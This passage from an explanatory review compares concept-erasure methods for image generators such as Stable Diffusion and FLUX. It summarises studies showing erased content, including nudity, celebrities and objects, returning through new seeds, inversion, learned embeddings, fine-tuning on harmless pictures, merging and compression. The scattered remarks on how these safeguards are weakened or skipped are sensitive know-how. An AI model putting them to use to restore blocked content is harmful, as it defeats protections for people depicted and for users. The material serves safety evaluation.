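| None (original model) | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| ACE | 14.0 | 12.3 | 4 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

The paper's headline figure, that nudity returns in up to 55% of images, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had barely erased anything. For most methods the first two columns are close, so one seed per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate over 200 prompts, but it can't show that any particular prompt is safe. With ESD, if someone generates four images from each prompt that passed, up to a quarter of those prompts will produce nudity at least once, or fewer if the failures cluster in a few prompts.

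Failures probably cluster around certain prompts. The ESD figures imply that prompts that failed on the benchmark's seed also failed on about half of the other seeds, compared with 7% for prompts that passed. Wording therefore still matters a great deal, and the seed determines the outcome in borderline cases.

The choice of judge also changes the results. For ESD over 20 seeds, NudeNet found nudity in 5.3% of images and Open-NSFW2 in 12.8%. Human annotators, who saw images from 100 prompts, found it in 24.0%. The methods ranked in a similar order, but the human figure is nearly twice the figure in the table.

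These prompts made the unedited model draw nudity about 85% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new seed would bring nudity back for a benign user. The criticism of single-seed testing applies less to objects, which Gandikota and colleagues tested with hundreds of images per class.

Komaei Koma and colleagues blame the way erasure methods sample noise during training. A method such as ESD draws its starting noise at random, but an unwanted concept may appear only from certain noise. Training has to be short to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so many updates go to starting points that were already harmless. Their remedy, adaptive noise sampling, concentrates the updates where the concept still appears:

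1. Draw 20 samples of starting noise and generate an image from each.
2. Let a classifier give each image a score $A_i$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the concept.
3. Give each sample the weight $w_i = A_i / (\hat Z + \gamma)$, where $\hat Z$ is the average of the 20 scores and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Update the model on the four samples with the largest weights, using the erasure method's usual loss multiplied by $w_i$.

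This reduced the failure rate over 20 seeds from 12.8% to 5.0% for ESD, from 12.3% to 1.5% for ACE and from 17.3% to 8.2% for Receler. Among prompts that had passed, ESD's failure rate on other seeds fell from 7% to 2%. Effects on image quality were mixed. The search also increased the time to erase with ESD from 4 hours 28 minutes to 7 hours 32 minutes on one graphics processor.

The remedy works, but the explanation for it is less convincing. UCE solves for its new weights directly and samples no noise, yet nudity still returned in 25% of images from prompts that had passed. Any erasure that makes a concept rarer without eliminating it will succeed on some seeds and fail on others. The classifier also adds information to the training that the original methods lack. ESD's failure rate fell to 6.0% with a pool of only four samples and none discarded, so most of the gain came without a wide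 search for bad seeds.

The remedy also helped on newer models, but less. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced failures over 20 seeds from 31.1% to 23.5% with an erasure method called DUO. On FLUX.1 [dev], it reduced the rate from 25.1% to 17.6% with EraseAnything, compared with 38.9% for the unedited model.

### A picture or a learned embedding

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested concept erasure with inputs that go beyond ordinary words. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday things, including cats, ships and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the percentage of images in which the erased object appeared.

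The learned embeddings came from textual inversion, which finds a new text vector for the subject of a picture. The picture inputs came from latent inversion, which is common in image editing. An editing program runs the sampler backwards from a picture to find noise that would produce it, then generates forwards again, usually with a changed prompt.

In the white-box tests, the researchers computed the embedding or noise with the erased model. In the black-box tests, they computed it with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave the result to the erased model. The table gives concept reproduction rates as percentages.

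| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Embedding from the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| The same, from deliberately altered pictures | 74.0 | 54.2 | 15.1 |
| Embedding from the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Picture inverted with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Picture inverted with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
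| Picture inverted with the erased model, prompt naming the object | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |

Using an embedding that someone else trained on the original model is most like downloading a shared file. It raised the average rate by 15 to 17 percentage points for ESD and UCE, but did not raise it for Receler. Results varied widely between objects. With UCE, the rate rose from 9.3% to 62.0% for cats but fell from 36.0% to 7.3% for aeroplanes.

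Anyone who runs an open model at home has white-box access, not just attackers. An owner who teaches an erased model to draw her own dog, unaware that the developer erased dogs, would be doing ordinary personalisation, though she would still be supplying pictures of the erased thing because she wants it drawn. Doing the same with photographs of an erased celebrity is much harder to call accidental. The third row involves altering the pictures to weaken the erasure, which a benign user would have no reason to do.

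Editing a picture with the same erased model is also ordinary use. But the empty prompt, which gave the highest rates, asks for no edit and mostly returns the picture the user put in. The sampler's formula helps explain why. DDIM, the sampler in these tests, moves from one step to the next by

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

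Here $\epsilon$ is the network's noise prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ describes how much of the clean picture remains at step $t$. Inversion uses the same formula with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$. If the network predicts the same noise at two neighbouring steps, the backward and forward steps cancel exactly, whatever the network has learned. An empty prompt also makes the bracket in the guidance formula zero, so guidance doesn't move the image off this path.

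A high rate with the empty prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model could draw the object unaided. A model that had never learned the object would be a useful control, but the benchmark doesn't include one. One result doesn't fit this account. When Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and redrew them with an erased version 1.4, ESD's rate was 89.9%, well above the 57.3% in the table, even though the two models match less closely.

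Prompts with some content better reflect how people edit pictures. When the prompt was just "image" or "object", white-box rates were between 48% and 77%, still far above those for a text prompt alone. However, the reference pictures were all generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion rather than taken from users, and each was meant to show the erased object as its subject. A holiday photograph with a car in the background, given to a model that has had cars erased, would be a clearer case of accidental return, but the benchmark didn't test one.

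Weng and colleagues propose a repair called IRECE. At one early step of generation, it uses the cross-attention maps for the erased word to locate the object in the unfinished image and replaces that region with fresh noise. The model then continues generating. For white-box inversion with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the rate at which the erased concept returned from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE.

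Cars still appeared in 82% of UCE's images. The repair can also replace part of a user's own picture with something else, such as a different animal. The repair doesn't change the weights, so anyone running the model locally can skip it.

### A faster sampler or a different model

Stable Diffusion 1.4 typically takes 50 steps to make an image, while SDXL-Turbo takes one to four. Its developers distilled it from SDXL, a larger model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, by training it to reach a similar result in fewer steps. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied older erasure methods to SDXL-Turbo and measured the forgetting success rate, the percentage of images in which a classifier did not find the concept. The table shows the results for ESD, with the unedited SDXL-Turbo's score in brackets.

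| Concept | SD 1.4, 50 steps | SDXL, 30 steps | SDXL-Turbo, 4 steps | SDXL-Turbo, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 77.2 | 61.6 | 25.1 (11.6) | 7.4 (7.4) |
| Van Gogh | 98.0 | 92.8 | 1.1 (7.7) | 59.0 (57.7) |
| Church | 60.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 (0.8) | 0.8 (1.6) |
| Parachute | 58.0 | 10.0 | 82.8 (2.0) | 1.6 (1.6) |

With one step, ESD did practically nothing. It scored 59.0% for Van Gogh, but the unedited model scored almost the same because its one-step pictures often lacked a recognisable Van Gogh style. The 82.8% for parachutes is also misleading, because Xiahou and colleagues inspected those images and found them dense, abstract and cartoonish.

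Xiahou and colleagues suspect that the small number of steps is part of the cause. ESD learns from partly denoised images, which a one-step model doesn't produce. The results for nudity and Van Gogh fit this explanation, since ESD still worked fairly well on 30-step SDXL. But ESD had already failed to erase churches and parachutes on SDXL, so the larger model must also cause problems. UCE's average similarly fell from 66.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 45.0% on SDXL, before any reduction in steps. On SDXL-Turbo, it was 31.7% with four steps and 41.5% with one.

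In nearly all of these cases, the erasure failed from the start. Xiahou and colleagues applied each method directly to SDXL-Turbo, and the concept never properly went away, so it could not come back. A developer who checks the erased model before release would notice this. The researchers didn't test whether an erasure that works in ordinary SDXL disappears when someone later converts that model into a fast one. That would be more dangerous, because the original check would have passed.

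The test of their own method, ConceptACP, comes closer to showing what happens when a user changes the number of steps. The method finds internal features linked to the concept and retrains a single cross-attention block to suppress them. After training with one-step generation, it averaged 80.0% at one step and 69.1% at four. Most of the drop came from Van Gogh, whose score fell from 95.9% to 62.5%, while the score for nudity rose slightly. At least for this method, an erasure trained at one step can largely survive a change to four.

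### Adding safety guidance to an erased model

A service that doesn't fully trust its erasure might add guidance during generation as a second safeguard. SAFREE, for example, moves prompt vectors away from a list of unsafe words. In Komaei Koma and colleagues' seed test, it reduced nudity on an unedited model from 85.2% to 35.9% over 20 seeds.

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the benefit of such guidance can disappear on an erased model. They erased nudity or violence from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DUO, which trains on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures, and then added either SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion. At one strength of erasure, DUO alone blocked nudity for 71.6% of prompts. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion left the figure at 71.6%, and adding SAFREE lowered it to 68.4%. With a stronger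 erasure, adding SAFREE lowered the figure from 92.6% to 84.2%.

The reason is visible in the term that Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts from the noise prediction at each step:

$$\mu\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_n, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)]$$

Here $c_n$ stands for the unsafe words and $\mu$ sets the strength of the guidance. The difference in brackets is supposed to point towards the unwanted content, so subtracting it steers the image away from that content. But erasure trains the model not to respond to those words. If "nudity" now has the same effect as an empty prompt, the difference is zero and the guidance does nothing, even when another prompt still leads to a nude image.

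At $\eta = 1$, ESD's target reverses the concept's direction relative to the empty prompt. If a model matched that target exactly and kept its old prediction for the empty prompt, subtracting the term would push the image towards the concept. This remains a prediction, because Shin and colleagues tested only DUO.

Guidance did help against violence when the erasure was light. DUO's weakest setting blocked only 18.7% of violent images, and adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised that to 58.0%. But a stronger DUO setting blocked 61.3% without guidance and changed the pictures only slightly more. Adding guidance at that stronger setting raised the rate to 76.0%, which was better than DUO alone achieved for the same amount of change. The finding that guidance adds little is better supported for nudity than for violence. The nudity prompts were also adversarial, so they are weak evidence about a benign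 user's requests.

Shin and colleagues restored the guidance by replacing the unsafe words with an embedding learned from harmful pictures on the erased model. At the setting where DUO alone had blocked nudity for 71.6% of prompts, adding Safe Latent Diffusion with this embedding raised the rate to 98.9%. But the images differed more from what the original model would have produced, and the developer needs harmful pictures to learn the embedding. An embedding learned on one DUO model worked on versions with stronger or weaker erasure, so a developer may not have to learn a new one for every version.

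## Does fine-tuning on harmless pictures bring an erased concept back?

Fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring an erased concept back, and with several erasure methods it undoes the erasure almost completely. One test used ESD to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. After further training on pictures of ten other people, the model drew recognisable portraits of the erased celebrities 95% of the time. UCE's erasure of the same celebrities hardly changed.

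In most of these tests, the concept returned in response to prompts for it, but it seldom appeared without one. Some of the harmless pictures were also related to the erased concept, although they were described as "unrelated".

### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of content

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They erased a concept from a model, fine-tuned the model on pictures from the same general category that didn't contain the concept, and measured how often the concept appeared before and after fine-tuning. They released a preprint in 2024 and published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

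The tests covered ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff, SDD and Scissorhands. SDD is closely related to ESD. It trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, which is ESD's target with $\eta = 0$. Scissorhands, like SalUn, retrains only the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Erased content | Pictures used for fine-tuning | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 celebrities | 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, such as Elizabeth Taylor and Jimmy Carter | Portraits in which the GIPHY detector's first guess is the erased person named in the prompt |
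| Iron Man | Nine other characters, such as Gandalf and SpongeBob | Images in which Molmo confirms or names Iron Man |
| Cars, ships and birds | 40 pictures of other things, such as trout, bees and roses | Images that CLIP matches to the erased object, from prompts with its name or a synonym |
| Self-harm, hate, violence and harassment | Pictures for I2P prompts that had never produced an image Q16 flagged | Images that Q16 flags, from I2P prompts that usually produce such images |

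Fine-tuning lasted 1,000 steps and used LoRA for all models except those erased with UCE. LoRA brought nothing back in those models, so the researchers fine-tuned all the weights to give the concept a better chance of returning. The next table gives the preprint's scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after fine-tuning, as percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
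|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
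| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The clearest cases are those where the erasure initially worked well. After EraseDiff, CLIP detected almost no cars, ships or birds, but after training on 40 pictures of other things, nearly every prompt for one of those objects produced it. The celebrity result for ESD, 95.0%, is almost as striking because it is close to the detector's rate for the unedited model.

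Other results are weaker evidence. The model treated with SalUn still drew the erased objects in 83.1% of images before any fine-tuning, with an uncertainty of 53 percentage points, so there was little left to come back. SDD had failed on more than half of the celebrity portraits. When used to erase unsafe content, SDD damaged the model so badly that it could no longer draw anything, and the researchers left out the result.

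UCE's stability on unsafe content isn't a success either, because it had left 64.9% of the images unsafe before the fine-tuning. This fits the poor results that Ren and colleagues found with UCE on harmful content. However, UCE erased celebrities well, and they stayed erased after the fine-tuning.

The Iron Man results don't support Suriyakumar and colleagues' general claim that erased concepts resurged to a large degree across all tasks for the first five methods in the table, and modestly across all four tasks for MACE. Iron Man returned in only 10% to 13.3% of images for four of those five methods, and the test used just five prompt templates. MACE's Iron Man score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, which is within its margins of error (10.0 points before fine-tuning and 16.7 after), and its score on objects fell.

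On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the researchers tested only ESD, SDD and UCE, and did not test objects. ESD's celebrity score rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and its unsafe score from 15.5% to 78.0%, while its score for Iron Man stayed at zero. UCE's celebrity score again barely changed, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Versions 1.4 and 2.1 are similar models, so this repeats the earlier experiment more than it tests whether the effect generalises.

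### The number of concepts, the layers, the pictures and the steps

Resurgence increased sharply when ESD erased more concepts at once. Suriyakumar and colleagues found this by comparing the erasure of one, three and five objects, and of increasingly long lists of celebrities. The other six methods showed no such pattern. The comparison excluded Iron Man because no method could erase more than one character without badly damaging the others.

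To test which layers matter, the researchers erased a single celebrity and Iron Man with three versions of ESD. One changed only the cross-attention layers, one changed everything except those layers, and one changed all the weights. Changing the cross-attention layers mattered most for keeping the erased concepts from returning. Changing the other weights as well helped only slightly more.

A later comparison in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this conclusion. After ESD-u had erased golf balls, fine-tuning on only 50 images brought them back. ESD-x, which changes only the cross-attention layers, was about four times as robust. Gandikota and colleagues advise using ESD-u to erase nudity, but a user's later training may undo that erasure sooner than one made with ESD-x, although the comparison did not test nudity.

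UCE also edits only the cross-attention layers. To check whether its erasure lasts because later training leaves those layers alone, Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned them in full. With 5, 10 or 100 celebrities erased, the score never rose above 0.4%, and retraining all the weights gave the same range. They conjecture that UCE is stable because it maps a name directly to a broader concept such as "a person", whereas MACE mainly edits the words around the name and then relies on fine-tuning.

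Resurgence needs little data or training. In a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 LoRA steps on 250 pictures were enough to bring the detector's score to 12%, and the full 1,000 steps on 50 pictures brought it to 16%. The score rose with both more pictures and more steps. Since MACE was one of the two most stable methods in the main test, a hobbyist's brief training run could plausibly have a larger effect on a model that had concepts erased with ESD.

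### When the prompt asks for something else

The scores so far all come from prompts for the erased content. Suriyakumar and colleagues also noticed erased content appearing in response to prompts for something else, which they called incidental concept resurgence. In their example, MACE had erased cats, trucks, cars, ships and birds, but not aeroplanes. After this erasure, the model responded to the prompt "A photo of an airplane" with part of a plane with a wing on the ground. After fine-tuning on other objects, it produced a car from the same prompt.

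They measured how often erased objects appeared in images for 2,000 prompts that asked for objects the model should still draw. They counted an image only if it showed an erased object after fine-tuning and the image made before fine-tuning did not. The table compares those rates with the ordinary resurgence of the same three objects when the prompt named them. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Incidental, three objects erased | Incidental, five objects erased | Score when named, three objects erased |
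|---|---|---|---|
| SDD | 0.45 | 0.77 | 35.5 |
| UCE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| MACE | 0.30 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.00 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.3 |

The highest rate, 0.77%, is about 15 images in 2,000, and its margin of error (0.93 points) is larger than the rate. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider incidental resurgence the more worrying kind, because someone who never wanted a car could get one. It appears to be rare, at least for objects. Three methods had no cases, though with 2,000 prompts the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%.

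Methods that showed more of one kind of resurgence showed less of the other. The four methods whose erasures had almost completely failed by the end of fine-tuning produced practically no incidental cases, while the three that still suppressed most of the erased objects produced nearly all of them. One possible explanation is that a model whose erasure is still partly in force can confuse a plane with the erased object, while a fully recovered model can tell them apart. The broken aeroplane that MACE drew before fine-tuning is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, some incidental resurgence is a side effect of damage to neighbouring concepts, like the attribute leakage in Saha and colleagues' test.

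Another weakness is that the counting rule includes only images that change from clean to unwanted, not the reverse, so a few random classifier mistakes would look like incidental resurgence. The study also doesn't report how often the unedited model puts a car in a picture of a plane, which would be normal at an airport. It gives no incidental rates for celebrities, nudity or violence.

### From golf clubs to piano keyboards

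Suriyakumar and colleagues compared different erasures, but did not vary how similar the new pictures were to the erased concept. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) did so in *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They asked GPT-4o, a language model, for ten concepts related to the erased one, at five levels of decreasing similarity. For "golf ball", the list was golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. They then used a text-embedding model to score each concept's similarity, and trained on the concepts in the order set by those scores.

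The researchers used GPT-4o to write 50 prompts per concept that didn't mention golf balls, and Stable Diffusion 3 to make a picture from each. Pictures of golf clubs often include a ball, so they told the generator to avoid golf balls where the risk was high and used a classifier to discard pictures that still contained one. They erased the golf ball from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained the erased model on one concept after another, making eight passes through each set of 50 pictures.

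Their main measure is the revival point, the smallest number of concepts after which the erased one counts as back. It has two conditions:

1. The average CLIP score is within 0.02 of the unedited model's.
2. A classifier trained to recognise the erased concept finds it in at least 30% of images.

A revival point of zero means the model met the test before any fine-tuning, so the erasure had failed. A second measure restarts training from the erased model for each concept separately and continues until the CLIP score meets the first condition or training reaches 91 passes.

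The golf ball returned after four concepts with ESD-u and after three with SalUn. UCE, MACE and Receler never reached the revival point. Dogs returned after two concepts with ESD, and Van Gogh's style returned after one related style with SalUn. The table gives the percentage of test images in which the classifier found the erased concept before fine-tuning and after all ten concepts.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh | Brad Pitt | Nudity |
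|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98 | 100 | 98 | 68 | 95 |
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 3 → 54 | 24 → 73 |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | – | 4 → 33 | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | 4 → 24 | – |
| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | – | 0 → 61 |

The revival point can miss a large change. Fine-tuning raised the classifier's nudity rate from 16% to 70% after erasure with MACE, and from 0% to 61% after erasure with Receler. Neither counted as a revival, because the CLIP scores stayed too low. These scores measure how well a picture matches the whole prompt, so a picture can show nudity and still score low if the rest of the scene is wrong. The classifier's rate is the relevant figure for someone who doesn't want nude images.

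These results also qualify UCE's good record. Its erasure of dogs and Pikachu remained stable, but Brad Pitt reappeared in 24% of images, compared with 0.4% for Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrities. UCE never erased Van Gogh's style by this study's standard. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, UCE failed to erase even the golf ball, which still appeared in 80% of images before any fine-tuning, almost the opposite of another group's starting result with the same method and object. The paper suggests that the settings and the format of the text vectors may be the cause.

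Each golf ball or Van Gogh figure is based on 100 images from 20 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. A larger problem is that *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes the order of the fine-tuning concepts inconsistently in its supplement, once as increasing similarity to the erased concept and elsewhere as increasing distance from it. Most of the descriptions put the closest concepts first. If that is the correct order, the model had probably been fine-tuned on golf clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf by the time the golf ball returned, and the yoga mats and pianos came too late to explain it.

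George and colleagues conclude that concepts revive even when the fine-tuning prompts are general or unrelated. The revival points alone can't establish this, because each stage includes the effects of everything before it. The separate runs are better suited to the question because each starts from the erased model, so training on piano keyboards doesn't build on changes from training on golf clubs.

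### Pokémon, Naruto and five pictures of sneakers

Many people fine-tune a generator to imitate a drawing style, often with a ready-made dataset. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three such datasets on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD or SDD had removed nudity. Two of these, the Pokémon and Naruto sets, appear in tutorials for Diffusers, a popular software library. The third consists of drawings from Danbooru, a website for anime-style art. Kim and colleagues checked every picture by hand to make sure none openly showed exposed body parts, but they chose Danbooru drawings that were on the border between safe and unsafe.

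They then measured how often NudeNet found exposed body parts in images from four sets of prompts, some asking for nudity outright and some only hinting at it. In the table, "All weights" and "LoRA" refer to both the erasure and the later fine-tuning. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
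| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The first row is the control, in which fine-tuning the unedited model on the same pictures made nudity slightly less common. In the erased models, the same training made nudity more common in every case, so the pictures alone do not explain the increase. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model could inspect all of the Pokémon pictures and find nothing to reject.

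Most of these prompts were still attempts to get nudity or came close to it. Kim and colleagues also tried clean prompts, which describe people doing ordinary things. Of all the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to showing what a benign user would see. With ESD applied to all weights, exposed body parts appeared in 1% of images before fine-tuning, 3% after Pokémon, 11% after Naruto and 9% after Danbooru. With the LoRA version, the rate rose from 2% to 3%, 3% and 8%, in the same order.

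The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced exposed body parts for 14% of the clean prompts, so fine-tuning moved the erased model back towards the original's rate but not above it. The change from 1% to 3% could also be mostly detector error. The rise to 11% after fine-tuning on Naruto pictures is less likely to be error, because the same pictures reduced the unedited model's rate from 14% to 12%.

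Other erased content returned too. In models where ESD had been applied to all weights, fine-tuning raised the share of images that Q16 classified as harmful from 46.9% to between 61.0% and 72.6%, depending on the dataset. For Van Gogh, erasure had lowered the CLIP score from 0.313 to about 0.17 on images made from the titles of his famous paintings. Fine-tuning recovered between a tenth and just over half of that loss, which suggests that his style partly returned.

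The type of fine-tuning made a large but inconsistent difference. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues erased nudity with ESD and measured the share of images classed as unsafe before and after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures. When erasure and fine-tuning both changed all the weights, the share rose from 9.2% to 13.6%. When both used LoRA, it rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When erasure changed all the weights and fine-tuning used LoRA, it went from 9.2% to 8.9%. But LoRA fine-tuning doesn't always preserve an erasure. Suriyakumar and colleagues also used it after ESD, and most of the celebrities they had erased came back.

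Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the Pokémon set from 5 to 848 pictures. Larger sets led to more unsafe images over a long training run. With the smallest sets, safety deteriorated early and then levelled off. In both full and LoRA fine-tuning, nudity returned before the images showed much of the Pokémon style. Someone who stops early because the new style is still weak may therefore end up with a model that already produces nudity again.

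In their smallest experiment, Kim and colleagues used DreamBooth to train a LoRA on five photographs of sneakers while a separate erasure LoRA was attached to the model. They then loaded the sneaker LoRA into the unedited model, without the erasure. This model produced harmful images 62% of the time, compared with 32% when the sneaker LoRA had been trained without the erasure attached. The first sneaker LoRA had apparently learned to counteract the erasure, and continued to have that effect when the erasure was absent. The experiment doesn't measure how often the erased model itself would produce harmful images after being fine-tuned on sneakers.

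### How unrelated were the pictures?

The three studies are easiest to compare on ESD, which all of them tested. Their scores measure different things and can't be ranked against one another, but they show how wide a range of pictures the word "unrelated" covers.

| Study | Erased concept | Harmless pictures | Change with ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | 100 celebrities | Ten other celebrities | 14.4% → 95.0% |
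| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Cars, ships and birds | Trout, bees, roses and other things | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| *The Illusion of Unlearning* | Golf ball | Golf clubs to piano keyboards | 0% → 54% |
| Kim and colleagues | Nudity | Pokémon | 11.5% → 17.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Nudity | Danbooru drawings | 11.5% → 40.0% |

The celebrity pictures are unrelated only in that they show different people. They still show famous faces, and their captions share a phrase with the test prompts. The model was trained on captions such as "A portrait of Elizabeth Taylor" and tested on "A portrait of" followed by an erased name. Because the text encoder mixes the words of a prompt, relearning what to draw for one famous name in that phrase could help the model draw an erased one. The experiment can't separate the effect of the shared phrase from that of the shared subject.

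The object test has the same overlap in wording, with "a photo of the" before each noun, but trout and roses have little in common with cars and ships. It is therefore the strongest evidence that the pictures needn't resemble the erased concept. However, Suriyakumar and colleagues generated the training pictures and don't name the generator. If it was the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pictures carried some of the original model's tendencies, and training on them could move the erased model back towards the original in a way that a user's own photographs would not.

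The other two studies avoid that problem. *The Illusion of Unlearning* used pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, and Kim and colleagues used collections of existing drawings. The Pokémon set, which contains no people and is therefore the most distant from nudity, had the smallest effect with both ESD and SDD. Naruto's human characters came next, and the borderline Danbooru drawings had the largest effect. This suggests that pictures closer to the erased concept do more harm. But the three sets also differ in other ways, and for Van Gogh's style the order changed when ESD used LoRA.

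Fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept itself can bring the concept back. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), for example, 100 LoRA steps on Van Gogh imitations restored his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after several kinds of erasure. Such a test deliberately teaches the model what the developer removed, so it provides little evidence about whether erased concepts return by accident.

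### Evidence from newer generators

The results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or, in a few cases, 2.1. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 [dev], a newer transformer model, with a LoRA on the Pokémon pictures. Before fine-tuning, only 3% of its images contained an artist's signature, though the prompts asked for one. After 2,000 steps, 25% did, although the Pokémon pictures have no signatures. With the Danbooru set, the share was around 30%, but a few of those drawings are signed. Nudity also appeared more often in the sample images after 1,500 steps, but Kim and colleagues give no rate.

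This is evidence that harmless fine-tuning can make a newer model draw something it seldom drew before. It isn't a test of concept erasure, because Kim and colleagues didn't erase anything from FLUX. They assume that its developer trained it to avoid such content, but the developer hasn't published how. Signatures might have been rare for another reason, such as the final stage of training favoring clean images.

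There are reasons to expect a different result from an erased transformer, but they don't show which way it would differ. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no separate cross-attention, so UCE edits the first layers that process the text instead. UCE might not remain stable under fine-tuning when the edit is made there.

*Z-Erase* (2026) presents an erasure method for single-stream transformers, a newer design that processes text and image together in one sequence. The paper tests whether adding the method's LoRAs damages other pictures, which doesn't show what happens when a user trains the model further.

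None of these fine-tuning tests, including those from 2025 and 2026, involves erasing a known concept from FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 and then training the model on harmless pictures. A researcher could do this with existing techniques by erasing a set of celebrities from FLUX, fine-tuning the model on the Pokémon set, and comparing the results with those of an unedited FLUX given the same training.

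## Can later erasures, combined add-ons or compression undo an earlier erasure?

A later erasure can undo an earlier one. In one test on Stable Diffusion 2, erasing parachutes almost eliminated them, but they came back in 57% of images after the researchers also erased oranges. With most published methods, though, repeated erasure mainly damages everything else the model generates. Blending an erased model with its original can also restore the concept. There is much less evidence on stacked LoRAs and compression.

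Suppose a developer erases cars from a model, publishes it and later has to erase something else. A hobbyist then adds a LoRA for watercolours, blends the result with another model and compresses it to run on a laptop. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\Delta$ the change that erased cars. The table shows the effect of applying each step directly to the erased model, $\theta_0 + \Delta$.

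| Step | Weights afterwards | What happens to the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Second erasure | $\theta_0 + \Delta + \Delta_2$ | $\Delta$ stays, but $\Delta_2$ can work against it |
| Community LoRA at strength $s$ | $\theta_0 + \Delta + sBD$ | $\Delta$ stays, but the add-on can work against it |
| Merge with another fine-tuned version of the original | $\theta_0 + \alpha\Delta + (1-\alpha)\Delta_{\text{other}}$ | $\Delta$ shrinks to a fraction $\alpha$ |
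| Quantisation (storing weights with fewer digits) | $\theta_0 + \Delta + \text{rounding error}$ | The error can be larger than $\Delta$ in many weights |
| Distillation (training a second model to imitate the first) | A new set of weights | The new model learns the erasure only as far as its training covers it |

### A second request in two dimensions

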